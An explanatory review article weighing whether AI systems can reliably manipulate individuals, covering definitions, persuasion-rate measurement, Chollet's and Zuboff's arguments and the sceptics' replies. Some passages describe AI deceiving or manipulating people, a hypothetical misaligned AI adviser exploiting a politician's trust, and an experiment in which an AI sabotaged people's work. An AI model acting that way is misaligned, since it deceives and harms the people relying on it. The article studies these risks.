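# Whether AI systems can reliably manipulate what individuals do

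## What reliable manipulation means and how it is measured

Manipulation by artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of AI systems to change what people think or do by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses. Concern centres on three technologies. Recognition software identifies people from their faces or voices, and related programs estimate private traits from the data people leave behind. Recommender systems choose and order the posts, videos or products that each user sees. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, can argue for a position for as long as the other person keeps replying.

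The dispute is about what an operator could do by combining these and aiming them at one person, the target. An operator is whoever runs the system and chooses its purpose, such as a company, a state, a campaign or a fraudster. Some writers expect that a well-equipped operator could steer the target's actions. Others hold that people are hard to influence and that laboratory results overstate the operator's power. Part of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because writers use "manipulate" and "reliably" to mean different things.

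### Persuasion, coercion, nudging and manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes a broad and a narrow sense of "persuasion". In the broad sense, it covers almost any way of changing someone's mind, even threatening them with a gun. In the narrow sense, it means giving reasons that the other person can reflect on and evaluate. Researchers who run experiments mostly use a fairly broad sense. In economics, for example, *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009) includes every message sent with an interest in changing the receiver's behaviour, whether or not it is informative, and excludes only payment and force. So a study that finds a chatbot persuasive has usually shown that people changed, but much less about how the chatbot changed them.

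Coercion works by limiting a person's options. Susser and colleagues imagine the manager of a car dealership who wants her sales team to work late. If she argues that long summer evenings bring in more customers, or offers overtime pay, she is persuading them. If she threatens to sack anyone who refuses, she is coercing them, because she has left them no acceptable alternative. Her staff still understand what is happening. But if she has no authority to sack anyone, the threat is a bluff and she is manipulating them.

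Nudging is gentler. It means arranging the setting of a choice so that people tend to pick one option, without forbidding anything or changing prices much. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit at eye level is nudging customers to choose it.

Susser and colleagues consider an influence manipulative if it is hidden, meaning that the manipulator intends the target not to notice it or not to understand it. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, and tailoring the attempt to one person makes it more worrying, but neither is necessary. (Their companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), does include both in its definition of *online* manipulation.) They accept that their account has some odd consequences. If your friends know that you want to drink less, and they keep you sober by quietly posting accurate articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them,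 they have manipulated you, even though the information was true and you approve of the result. They would not have manipulated you if they had openly waved martinis at you until you gave in.

Nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are rarely secret, yet people commonly call them manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) therefore treats them as a serious obstacle to the view that manipulation is hidden influence. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who recognises a guilt trip either cannot resist it, and so is coerced, or can resist it and simply acts on a bad reason. This reply preserves the definition, but has the drawback that a chatbot that openly pleaded with a lonely user not to log off would not count as manipulating them.

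Researchers at Google DeepMind start from the weakness. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define manipulation as influence that deliberately gets round or degrades a person's capacity to reason, either by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information. They regard the process as a harm in itself, even when the attempt fails. Their colleague King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, gives a shorter version that brings in the result: exploiting emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to trick people into harmful choices. Susser and colleagues differ from both on failed attempts, since they think manipulation has taken place only if it affected the target's decision, and they speak of "manipulative practices" where nobody can tell. (Legal definitions add tests of their own.)

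In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which skips that process and deceives them.

These definitions agree about a fake investment adviser who invents returns. They disagree about a chatbot that a campaign has secretly instructed to favour one candidate, if the chatbot uses only true facts that the user could check. Susser and colleagues would call this manipulation because the aim is hidden. Simon's test points to persuasion because the reasons are open to inspection, though the user is mistaken about whose interests the chatbot serves. The DeepMind definition does not clearly classify the case. Akbulut and colleagues require transparent goals for rational persuasion, so the chatbot fails that test, but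 it has misstated no fact and may have exploited no bias. An earlier paper on which they build, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), acknowledges that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice" because many ordinary conversations mix the two.

The most workable definition for weighing evidence combines Simon's test with DeepMind's. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their emotional or cognitive weaknesses, and not by giving them reasons they can inspect. This is hard to measure because a participant who changed course may have responded to an honest argument in the same conversation. For that reason, Akbulut and colleagues called their outcome "persuasive efficacy", even though they had instructed the model to use manipulative tactics. Most of the experimental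 evidence therefore concerns how much people are influenced by any means, and is only indirect evidence about manipulation.

### Measuring an effect

People change their minds, give to charity and sign petitions without AI influence, so researchers measure a message's effect by randomly assigning people to receive it or to be in a control group that doesn't. With enough participants, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so any difference in outcomes beyond chance comes from the message. The average difference is called the treatment effect.

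The size of the measured effect depends on what the control group did. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) paid British adults to talk, for about seven minutes on average, with an AI model that tried to win their support for a petition. Their control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic. The control group of Akbulut and colleagues read information cards that favoured one option. The first comparison measures the effect of a persuasive conversation against no persuasion, and the second measures its advantage over the slanted cards. The same chatbot would probably show a smaller effect in the second.

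For a yes-or-no outcome, researchers report the effect in percentage points (pp), the difference between two percentages. In the second of Hackenburg and colleagues' two experiments, the persuasive conversation raised petition signing by 19.7 pp. Opinions are harder to compare across studies, because one study may use a seven-point scale and another a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers therefore often convert these results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary. In the same experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 SD. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile.

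Points on an opinion scale measure how far attitudes move, but they are easy to mistake for the percentage of people who changed sides. Simon cites a large British study in which conversations with AI moved attitudes by about 10 points on a 0-to-100 scale. This does not mean that one person in ten changed sides, because everyone might have shifted by 10 points with almost nobody crossing the midpoint, or a few people might have moved a long way while the rest stayed put. Simon compares a shift like this to someone going into a bar mildly opposed to beer and coming out lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

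### Why an attitude score is not an action

In these studies, an attitude is what people report thinking, and behaviour is what they do. An operator who wants money, a vote or a password has to influence behaviour. Attitudes are much easier to measure, so it would be useful if they predicted behaviour.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also produced the most petition signatures. They counted a petition as signed only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, agreed to receive updates and clicked to sign. The correlation was indistinguishable from zero in both experiments, at 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second.

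With only fifteen and eight data points, a moderate correlation could go undetected. The detailed results are more informative. Instructing the model to fill the conversation with information about the issue was one of the best ways to shift opinion but the least effective of the eight strategies at producing signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 pp. Letting the model combine all the techniques produced the largest increase in signing, at 23.7 pp. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did, so much of the AI's effect on behaviour came from getting sympathisers to act.

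An AI may change people's attitudes a lot but their behaviour only a little, or get them to act while barely changing their opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which compares AI with professional fundraisers, therefore tests attitudes and real-money donations in separate experiments. Measured actions can also be minor. Signing a petition takes a minute and an email address, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to behaviour with higher stakes.

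### The persuasion rate

A treatment effect in percentage points has a further limitation: it counts everybody, including people who needed no persuading. Suppose that 30 out of 100 people would take some action unprompted, and that in a comparable group of 100, all of whom receive a message, 50 take it. The effect is 20 pp. But the message had no work to do on the 30. Its real audience was the 70 who would otherwise have abstained, and it moved 20 of them, or 29%. Economists call this share the persuasion rate:

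persuasion rate = (treated share − control share) / (1 − control share)

With the invented figures, that is (0.50 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.29.

The correction can make a large difference. In a 1920s experiment described by DellaVigna and Gentzkow, a card reminding people to register as voters raised registration from 33% to 42%, a gain of 9 pp but a persuasion rate of 13.4%. At the low end of the range, *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (Jun and Lee, 2025) reanalysed a study of 56 televised election debates. It found that watching a debate raised the share of voters whose stated intention matched their eventual vote by at most 0.7 pp, a persuasion rate of at most about 3%.

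The simple formula holds only if everyone in the treated group receives the message and nobody in the control group does. That is roughly true when researchers pay people to take part in a conversation, but rarely true of a leaflet or a television channel. DellaVigna and Gentzkow correct for this by also dividing by the difference in exposure between the two groups. If a mailing raises turnout by 1 pp but reaches only a tenth of the treated group, and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 50%. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the effect of persuasion*, show that when people differ in how they respond, the corrected figure may not describe any actual group, and that a common approximation to it can even exceed 100%. When they reanalysed data on Fox News and voting in the United States, they could only place the persuasion rate for the whole population between 1% and 99%.

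The formula also assumes that the attempt puts nobody off. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, note that forceful or manipulative messages may provoke resistance, so the assumption is least safe for the kind of influence considered here. Without it, the persuasion rate in the invented example could be anywhere from 29% to 71%. At the low end, the message moved 20 of the 70 people who would not have acted and put off no one. At the high end, it moved 50 of those 70 but put off all 30 people who would have acted without it. In both cases, 50 people act.

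### What "reliably" requires

Writers on AI and influence often run together three claims that need quite different evidence.

In the weakest sense of reliable manipulation, a system has an average effect on a population. Randomised experiments are good at testing this. Even a small effect can matter to someone who doesn't much care which individuals respond. A fraudster who writes to a million people can make a lot of money from a low success rate, and a political campaign may need only a few votes in every hundred.

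A stronger claim is that an operator can pick one person and expect to succeed. In the invented example, an operator who chose an abstainer at random would fail about seven times in ten. The experiment would not help the operator choose a better target, because someone who acts after the message might have acted anyway and, as Jun and Lee stress, nobody can tell from the data which individual was persuaded. To do better, an operator would need to know in advance who is open to influence, or find an approach that fits the particular person.

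The operator could also try again. If each attempt has a fresh 29% chance of working on each abstainer, five attempts would succeed with about 81% of them. If the 29% is instead a fixed group of susceptible people, five attempts would achieve no more than one. A single round of messages would produce the same 30 and 50 in either case, so the original experiment isn't enough to tell which is true.

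The strongest claim is that manipulation can give lasting control over many of a target's choices. Philosophers discuss an extreme version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls global manipulation. It reprograms all or most of a person's mental states, usually by imagined means such as direct engineering of the brain. Control well short of that could still be alarming, but it is far harder to achieve than a single success. An operator with a 90% chance of getting its way on each of ten independent decisions would get its way on all ten only about 35% of the time.

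Only the second and third claims describe reliable manipulation. To test the second, researchers need to try repeatedly to manipulate the same people, or record predictions about named individuals beforehand and check them afterwards. To test the third, they would have to follow those people through many decisions over months and compare them with a similar group that nobody was trying to manipulate.

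## The case that combined systems can steer a person

Writers who think an operator could control a chosen person usually attribute that power to combining two abilities, recording what people do and choosing what they see next, rather than to a single brilliant message. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made this argument in a March 2018 Twitter thread, which Morlock Elloi reposted to a mailing list in *Please show some conscience* (2018).

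### Chollet's loop

Chollet started from the fact that people increasingly work, socialise and follow the news online. A company that runs a social network can record much of this activity. It also decides which articles its users read, whose posts they see and who sees theirs. In AI terms, the company has both perception and action, and anyone with both is "looking at an AI problem".

He was referring to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring it closer to a goal. He described the steps in a later interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*. The operator observes a person's current state of mind, predicts how they would react to different pieces of content, shows them the piece most likely to move them in the desired direction, and then repeats the cycle. Chollet thought this "reinforcement loop for human behavior" could run continuously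 and on whole populations. The operator would need a measure of success and many chances to try, but would not need to know why a particular post worked.

He expected the loop to succeed because the flaws in human psychology, unlike known flaws in software, "never get patched". In the interview he gave political examples. People's political beliefs are tied to their identity, and an operator that controls the news feed can show them only news that supports a particular view. The operator can also encourage them to post an opinion and then choose who sees it. Approval from people who agree strengthens the belief, while attacks from opponents make the person hesitate to repeat it, so the operator picks the audience according to whether it likes the opinion. It can do this without writing anything itself, and the replies may all be sincere.

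Chollet agreed when the interviewer suggested that such a system could turn everybody into a Republican or everybody into a Democrat. His examples support a weaker claim, because people who stop posting an opinion after a hostile reception may still hold it and vote accordingly. Chollet said only that "maybe" they would stop believing it.

The feeds already existed by 2018, so he also had to explain why nobody had yet achieved mass control. His answer was that "we're really bad at AI". He wrote that until 2015 the whole advertising industry chose its targets with logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and that the bots hostile states ran on social media contained little or no AI. AI has improved enormously since 2018, so if weak algorithms were the main obstacle, signs of control should now be much easier to find.

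The operator Chollet had in mind was Facebook. According to the science magazine Nautilus, the journalist Glenn Greenwald praised the thread but added that Google also exploited AI with little public oversight. Chollet replied that "essentially nothing" about the threat applied to Google, his employer, because only Facebook combined an opaque news feed with large experiments on its users' moods and opinions. By the time of the interview, he was worried about large companies and governments in general. He also thought feeds were already doing harm without anyone intending to manipulate users, because their algorithms maximised engagement (clicks, reactions and time spent) and so favoured outrageous stories. This differs from steering because an operator who only wants clicks has no particular opinion or action in mind for the user.

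### From predicting behaviour to shaping it

In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, explains why ordinary companies would want to build such a loop. She traces the motive to Google in 2001. The company had been using records of people's searches to improve its search engine. When investors pressed it for revenue after the dot-com crash, it also began using the records to match advertisements to users. Zuboff uses the term "behavioural surplus" for data that a company collects beyond what its service needs. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. The money came from advertisers, who in Zuboff's account were buying predictions of what users would do.

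Competition then pushed companies to make better predictions. They gathered more data, and later more kinds of data, from cars and homes as well as web pages. Eventually, Zuboff writes in an essay for the innovation foundation Nesta, they discovered that the most predictive data come from intervening in people's behaviour to "nudge, coax, tune, and herd" them. A company that can influence what people do has less need to be good at forecasting it. In the Harvard Gazette's *High tech is watching you* (2019), she calls this stage "economies of action" and says that companies use subtle cues, rewards and punishments to push people towards the most profitable outcomes. She told The Intercept (2019) that they do this because they want to guarantee those outcomes to their customers.

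Zuboff's operator is therefore a whole class of businesses, which she thinks now extends to insurance, health and education. These businesses don't need to change anyone's worldview. In one of her examples, a car's voice assistant recommends restaurants and succeeds if the driver stops for lunch at the right one. Politics is secondary in her account. She told FEPS, a European policy foundation, that Cambridge Analytica, the data firm that assisted Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had used the same methods that companies use every day for commercial ends.

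Google's revenue is good evidence that advertisers valued its predictions, but weaker evidence that Google changed what people did. For example, a shoe company may want to advertise to someone who has already decided to buy running shoes, but the advertisement may have no effect on whether that person buys a pair. Only a comparison with a control group could show that a company was shaping people's behavior and not just predicting it.

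### Systems that talk

While Chollet's operator chooses among things that other people have written, a chatbot can write something new for each person and answer their objections. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) argued that this could make personal persuasion cheap enough to use on millions of people at once. A chatbot can produce many possible replies and send the one that seems most likely to persuade. It does not get tired, and it can contact someone as often as works best. A chatbot that encourages patients to exercise can also draw on its conversations with every other patient, which would soon outnumber any doctor's.

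Burtell and Woodside thought companion chatbots would have a further advantage, because people come to trust them. The developers of Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft in China, designed it to keep conversations going. Its sessions averaged 23 turns, compared with nine in text-message conversations between humans. Users of another companion, Replika, became comfortable sharing intimate details fairly quickly. Burtell and Woodside imagined a user talking to such a companion after a televised election debate. The chatbot asks what the user thought, then steers the conversation to cast doubt on one candidate, using points chosen for that user.

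Anyone with enough money, data and expertise could operate a combined system, and tight regulation of companies might shift the advantage to states or criminals. There might also be nobody directing the persuasion. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, although nobody at Google had intended it to persuade him. Burtell and Woodside therefore define AI persuasion without requiring intent. They feared that if machines came to hold most of society's persuasive power, people might drift towards beliefs that made them more predictable or more profitable, and humans could lose some control over their future.

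Burtell and Woodside were less sure than Chollet that an operator could direct this power. They noted that chatbots have no body or first-hand experience, and that many people distrust new technology. They also warned against overestimating how precisely anyone can control the effect of an idea. Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* to win support for socialism, but his readers demanded safer food instead. An operator could likewise have a large effect on a target without getting the action it wanted.

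The philosopher Luciano Floridi, who draws on their paper, calls AI's new form of influence "hypersuasion" and emphasises that it is relentless, cheap, widely available and tailored to each person. On this view, the danger comes more from many operators, some with good aims, than from one company with uniquely detailed knowledge of its users.

In October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in a post that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed humans in general intelligence. He did not say who would operate the AI or how the persuasion would work. Because humans often fail to persuade each other, an AI could be more persuasive than any person and still fail with most of the people it talked to. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) quotes Altman's post to dispute that such power has appeared outside experiments, alongside an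 October 2026 post in which Elon Musk predicted that super-persuasive AI would "one-shot" many people, possibly including himself. In video games, the term means defeating an opponent with a single blow, so Musk's picture is almost the opposite of Chollet's slow loop.

### The claim that steering already happens

A writer using the name "trevor" went further in a series of 2023 posts on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. In trevor's view, the necessary technology had existed for years, and large technology companies and intelligence agencies had probably already used it.

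The central tool in these posts is the multi-armed bandit algorithm, which tries several options, uses the successful ones more often and occasionally retests the others. A platform could show people different combinations of posts and use the algorithm to learn which ones make them return more often or become less interested in a cause. *Helpful examples to get a sense of modern automated manipulation* adds two ways to make the search more precise. The operator could record reactions that people do not know they are giving, such as eye movements and brief facial expressions. It could also experiment on people who resemble the target, then use on the target only what worked on those people.

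In one of trevor's hypothetical cases, a blogger opposes Western involvement in the war in Ukraine. An intelligence agency finds out which kinds of comment reduce the blogger's motivation. It arranges for people who write such comments to see the posts about Ukraine, and for friendlier readers to see the other posts. The blogger gradually moves on to other subjects and believes that this was a free choice. The method resembles the choice of audience that Chollet describes, but here a state uses it on a particular person.

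Another of trevor's examples is the "clown attack", which makes an idea embarrassing by ensuring that people mostly hear it from someone they look down on. It exploits a weakness, the fear of losing status, without requiring any false statement.

The posts argue from what is technically possible and what governments would want, and their detailed cases are invented. Even so, trevor gave a 95% probability that American, Russian or Chinese companies or agencies had used methods of similar power to influence opinion about the Ukraine war or Covid. Trevor added that the model would be wrong if they had used only cruder methods such as censorship. Trevor commits more clearly than the other writers, but testing the claim would probably require leaked documents. A strong motive to build such a system does not show that it would work.

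### Six premises

None of these writers gives a complete step-by-step argument that combined systems can steer a chosen person. Their arguments together need six premises, each of which can be tested separately.

1. The system can identify the target and keep track of them. If so, recognition software should find the right person among many thousands in poor light or background noise, with few false matches. Good results on clear passport photographs would not be enough.

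2. The system can infer what moves the target. Its estimates should then be accurate for individuals whom it has not met before, and should beat a guess from age, sex and location. An operator also needs to know how the person will respond, which a label such as "extravert" or "conservative" may not reveal.

3. This knowledge strengthens influence. A message matched to a person should work better than the best message written for everybody. Comparing it with a deliberately mismatched message would be too easy a test, since the mismatch might itself put people off.

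4. Messages or feeds change actions. In randomised experiments, people who receive them should differ from the control group in what they buy, sign or give away, as well as in the opinions they report.

5. The effect holds in ordinary life. It should appear in field experiments, where people can ignore the message or ask a friend about it, and it should last long enough to affect the decision that the operator cares about.

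6. Feedback makes the influence stronger over time. A system that adjusts to each response should outperform one that sends a fixed series of messages, and its lead should grow with the number of rounds. Experiments that train a machine to steer people's choices test this most directly.

A failed premise would weaken some of these writers' arguments more than others. If using knowledge about a person made a message no more effective, the companies Zuboff describes could still profit by shifting average behaviour, but the intelligence agency in trevor's example would have little reason to study the blogger. Chollet's claim of lasting control over someone's worldview would lose its main support if feedback added nothing, though a fraudster might still obtain one password.

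### Why small effects might compound

A single post probably has a small effect, but Chollet's argument rests on influence "integrated over many years of exposure". Suppose, using invented figures, that a feed moves someone's attitude by 0.01 standard deviations each week, far too little to notice. If every shift lasts, the total after a year is 0.52 standard deviations, enough to take a person from the middle of the population to about the 70th percentile. But if half of the accumulated shift fades each week, the total never exceeds 0.02. So the argument depends heavily on how long each effect lasts. It also assumes that the pushes all go in the same direction, which is easier to believe if, as Chollet feared, one system has "complete control" of what a person reads.

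Small effects can also grow because the operator learns from failure. Repeating a message is useless against someone who is immune to it, but a system with a feedback loop can try something else. It can also pool results from many users, so that one person's response improves the next attempt on another.

This learning will be fastest for frequent behaviour. A platform may observe thousands of a person's clicks in a year, but at most a few votes and perhaps no change of job. An operator who wants to influence a rare decision would have to train the system on a more frequent behaviour and hope that the two are correlated.

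### Why the best evidence might be private

Several of these writers expect public research to understate the power of the systems. Academics can recruit a few thousand volunteers, while a platform can experiment on millions of people who do not know they are taking part. Zuboff argues that secrecy was part of the business from the beginning, because users would have refused if companies had asked permission. She cites a former Google executive's recollection that co-founder Larry Page opposed anything that might "stir the privacy pot and endanger our ability to gather data". She also thinks companies will never give up what they have learned from the data, because it is their main competitive advantage.

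Trevor adds that a system that measures everything can also measure suspicion. If users leave when they feel manipulated, the algorithm will drop the tactics they notice and keep the ones they don't. This makes the theory hard to test. Chollet took the irrelevance of most online advertisements as a sign of primitive targeting, while Trevor suggests that platforms avoid close matches because those would alarm people. If both clumsy and highly skilled operators would show irrelevant advertisements, then seeing such advertisements isn't evidence of either.

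Secrecy is not a reason to believe that proof exists, though it can explain why outsiders have not seen any. If companies sell guaranteed outcomes, as Zuboff says, they have to convince their customers that the outcomes would not have happened anyway. Some evidence should therefore exist outside the platforms, in advertisers' sales records and the results of political campaigns.

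## The case that influence is weak, and the case that it depends on the setting

Sceptics doubt that anyone can use data about people to control their behaviour, because people judge what they hear, draw on several sources and ignore most of the messages aimed at them. Sceptics rarely dispute that companies can identify people and collect data about them.

### People check what they are told

Much of this scepticism draws on a theory that the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier sets out in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021). Speakers and listeners often have different interests, so our ancestors needed to avoid falling for too many lies without missing useful warnings. Mercier concludes that humans evolved "open vigilance", a set of mental mechanisms for accepting most useful messages and rejecting most harmful ones.

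People compare a claim with what they already believe and consider whether the arguments for it are good. They also consider whether the speaker is likely to know and means them well. Mercier thinks people reject good information more often than they accept bad. Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic Yet* (2025) cites supporting evidence from an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. On average, participants were good at telling true news from false but too suspicious of true stories.

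Vigilant people can still change their minds. In the interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, Mercier says that dozens of experiments, perhaps hundreds, show people moving in the expected direction when they get a good argument from a source they trust, though maybe not as far as one would like. His theory therefore fits the chatbot experiments better than it first seems to, since Simon reports that the models that included more facts were more persuasive. Under his theory, bad arguments cannot easily succeed. Mercier expects mass persuasion to fail when it goes against people's incentives, preferences or values. So when people have good reason not to act, he denies the fourth of the six premises, that messages change actions.

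Vigilance can fail. Mercier himself once gave twenty euros to a stranger who claimed to be a doctor without his wallet. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* agrees that other writers have greatly exaggerated human gullibility, but doubts that vigilance makes deception rare or unsuccessful.

### Votes and brands

In March 2018, the technology news site The Verge replied to Chollet's thread. *If Facebook controls your mind* argued that mass control would require Facebook to be people's only source of news, but surveys showed that they used several. The article also cited research showing that political polarisation in the United States had grown fastest among the elderly, who used the internet least. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan supplied an estimate that one additional political advertisement changes the partisan vote of about two people in 10,000.

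People tie their political beliefs to their identity, and Chollet and The Verge drew opposite conclusions from this. Chollet thought it gave the operator a way to influence people, because approval and hostility from other users matter more when identity is at stake. The Verge thought it made political beliefs hard to change. Changing a parent's vote is much harder than getting them to try another brand, and while an algorithm might strengthen the beliefs people already hold, it would probably not turn conservatives into liberals. The two positions are compatible if social pressure can harden or silence an opinion more easily than it can reverse one.

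The Verge therefore denied that the fourth premise holds for political conversion. It also denied part of the fifth, that influence holds up in ordinary life, because a feed competes with other sources. But it conceded that people easily fall for a false news story and can switch brands, which is little less than the businesses in Zuboff's account need.

Evidence on commercial advertising makes even those businesses look less powerful. *Don't Panic Yet* describes an analysis of 751 estimates of how sales respond to advertising in the short term. Spending 1% more on advertising raised sales by 0.12% on average, and the median increase was only 0.05%. At the average rate, a company that doubled its advertising would sell about 9% more. But the estimates cover the years from 1940 to 2004, so they provide little evidence about feeds that learn from each user's behaviour.

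### Whether small effects add up

Chollet expected the effects of messages to accumulate over years, so his argument does not require any single message to do much. *Don't Panic Yet* answers with a field experiment that showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months. If each advertisement had moved two in every 10,000 of these voters, and the effects had simply added up, the campaign would have moved about 15% of them. The researchers detected only small effects on turnout. The comparison is loose, because turnout is a different outcome from the choice of candidate, but the result is hard to reconcile with steady accumulation.

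Other field experiments directly measured whether campaigns change which candidate people choose. The political scientists Kalla and Broockman combined 40 of them and ran nine more. In both sets, campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero in American general elections.

Repetition can also push people in different directions. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe a claim they have encountered before. Yet when researchers repeated false statements by Donald Trump, belief rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats. In other experiments the effect disappeared when people distrusted the source, as Mercier's theory would predict.

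None of these campaigns adapted its messages to each person's responses. The experiments are evidence against the idea that influence builds up through repetition, but they provide almost no evidence against the sixth premise, that feedback makes influence stronger over time.

### Getting people to listen

In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about the quantity, quality and personalisation of AI-made misinformation were overblown. By 2026, sceptics had to explain experiments in which AI was plainly persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), for example, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat professional canvassers and champion debaters in contests. Simon now accepts that AI can persuade, but calls this the "easy" part. Anyone using AI to persuade must first get someone's attention, and then shift a view that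 the person may have held for years.

Simon mainly denies the fifth premise. He also doubts the third, that knowledge of the target strengthens influence, because adapting answers to people's attitudes and demographic traits added little in the large British study he cites.

Chatbots produce text at almost no cost, but getting voters' attention is still expensive. Simon cites an estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for chatbots, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the same researchers found that traditional methods currently scale better.

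Tadepalli makes the point about attention more bluntly in an essay subtitled "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen". People in experiments have volunteered for a long conversation full of information, while a real canvasser has to get people's attention before they shut the door. Participants also treat the AI as a trustworthy source by default, and Tadepalli suspects that people willing to take part do not hold their beliefs very strongly. He calls persuading them under these conditions "easy-mode persuasion".

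Low engagement can greatly reduce the number of people a chatbot persuades. Suppose, using invented figures, that only 2% of the people it contacts talk to it, and that it persuades 20% of those. It then persuades four of every thousand people it contacts. This is a strong reason to reject the fifth premise for unsolicited political messages, but a weaker reason to think a particular target is safe, because the operator needs only that one person to engage.

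The target of manipulation may already trust the AI. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician who ignored an AI adviser's warning about an infrastructure bill, after which the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The next time the adviser objects, the politician pays attention. The vigilance Mercier describes offers limited protection here, because a good record is a sensible reason to trust an adviser. An operator who took control of the adviser after it had earned that trust would not need to overcome the politician's defences. Rival advisers could still expose bad advice if the politician could follow the argument.

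Mercier, The Verge, Simon and Tadepalli do little to challenge the first two premises, about identifying people and inferring what moves them. They also do not show that an adaptive system would fail to improve with practice. Their case that influence is weak is most convincing for mass political persuasion and least so when an operator already has the target's attention and trust.

### Why the setting matters

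A middle position accepts both the experimental results and the weak results outside experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on advanced AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, comes close to this position. It concludes that in experiments AI is often at least as good as non-expert humans at changing people's views, but it finds little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world or more effective there than human-made material.

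The review gives three reasons why influencing people may be harder in the real world. Putting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it. Being wrong has greater consequences outside a survey, so people have more reason to be careful. They may also hear competing views. These conditions vary, so influence should be stronger where they are absent.

In one of the review's examples, a study estimated that consumer complaints written by AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than those written by humans. A company's complaints department has to read what customers send, so getting attention, the main obstacle in Simon's account, is hardly a problem. Paying a refund also does not threaten anybody's political identity.

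Reliance can have a similar effect. In an experiment with 108 people working on realistic tasks, an AI that tried to sabotage their work raised their error rate by 40 points. The tasks took half an hour and involved documents of 40,000 words, too much to check in full. In another study, written messages about policy moved people's agreement by 9 points. The scales are too different to compare these figures directly, but someone who depends on a system for information is in a very different position from someone reading its opinion about a policy.

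The same software can affect people differently depending on what they believe about it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a person and others thought they were talking to an AI, but in both cases a language model wrote the replies and tried to reverse their opinion. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more.

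Tomaino's explanation is that people see an AI's position as fixed, so they think arguing with it is pointless. Arguing would have strengthened their own view by making them produce reasons for it. Participants argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank, when the researchers told them that the AI could change its mind or asked them to try to persuade it. The advantage also shrank when participants received a single message they could not reply to.

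This counts somewhat against the theory of open vigilance, because the participants lowered their resistance based on a belief about AI that had nothing to do with its honesty or knowledge. However, exercise times are a low-stakes subject on which to test vigilance. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) raises a broader concern that the training that makes chatbots useful also gives them traits that get past people's normal checks, but this is still a hypothesis.

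The *International AI Safety Report* leaves open whether present limits will last. It cites an estimate that persuasiveness rises by about 1.8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. Personalisation added about 3 points in some studies and little or nothing in others. Training a model on whether it had convinced people made it more persuasive. This only partly supports the sixth premise, because learning what works on people in general differs from learning to steer a particular person. The risk could increase sharply as people become more dependent on AI, or level off because the real world is complicated.

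### Forethought's estimate

Linch (2026) gives a more definite estimate in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Linch defines persuasion very broadly, to include deception, relationship-building, attracting attention and creating ideologies, as well as winning an argument. On that definition, Linch's best guess is that current AI falls between the median human and the median professional at their own job, such as an ordinary salesperson or diplomat. The two higher levels on Linch's scale are the best humans, such as Henry Kissinger at diplomacy, and anything meaningfully beyond them.

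This estimate is lower than the experimental results suggest. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), which appeared two months later, places AI between professionals and the best humans in laboratory settings but keeps the lower estimate for the real world, for two main reasons. The world shows few effects of such a powerful ability, and people in jobs that depend on persuasion have adopted AI at about the normal rate for office work. If AI could already do much of their work at a professional level, Linch would expect adoption to look more like that among software engineers.

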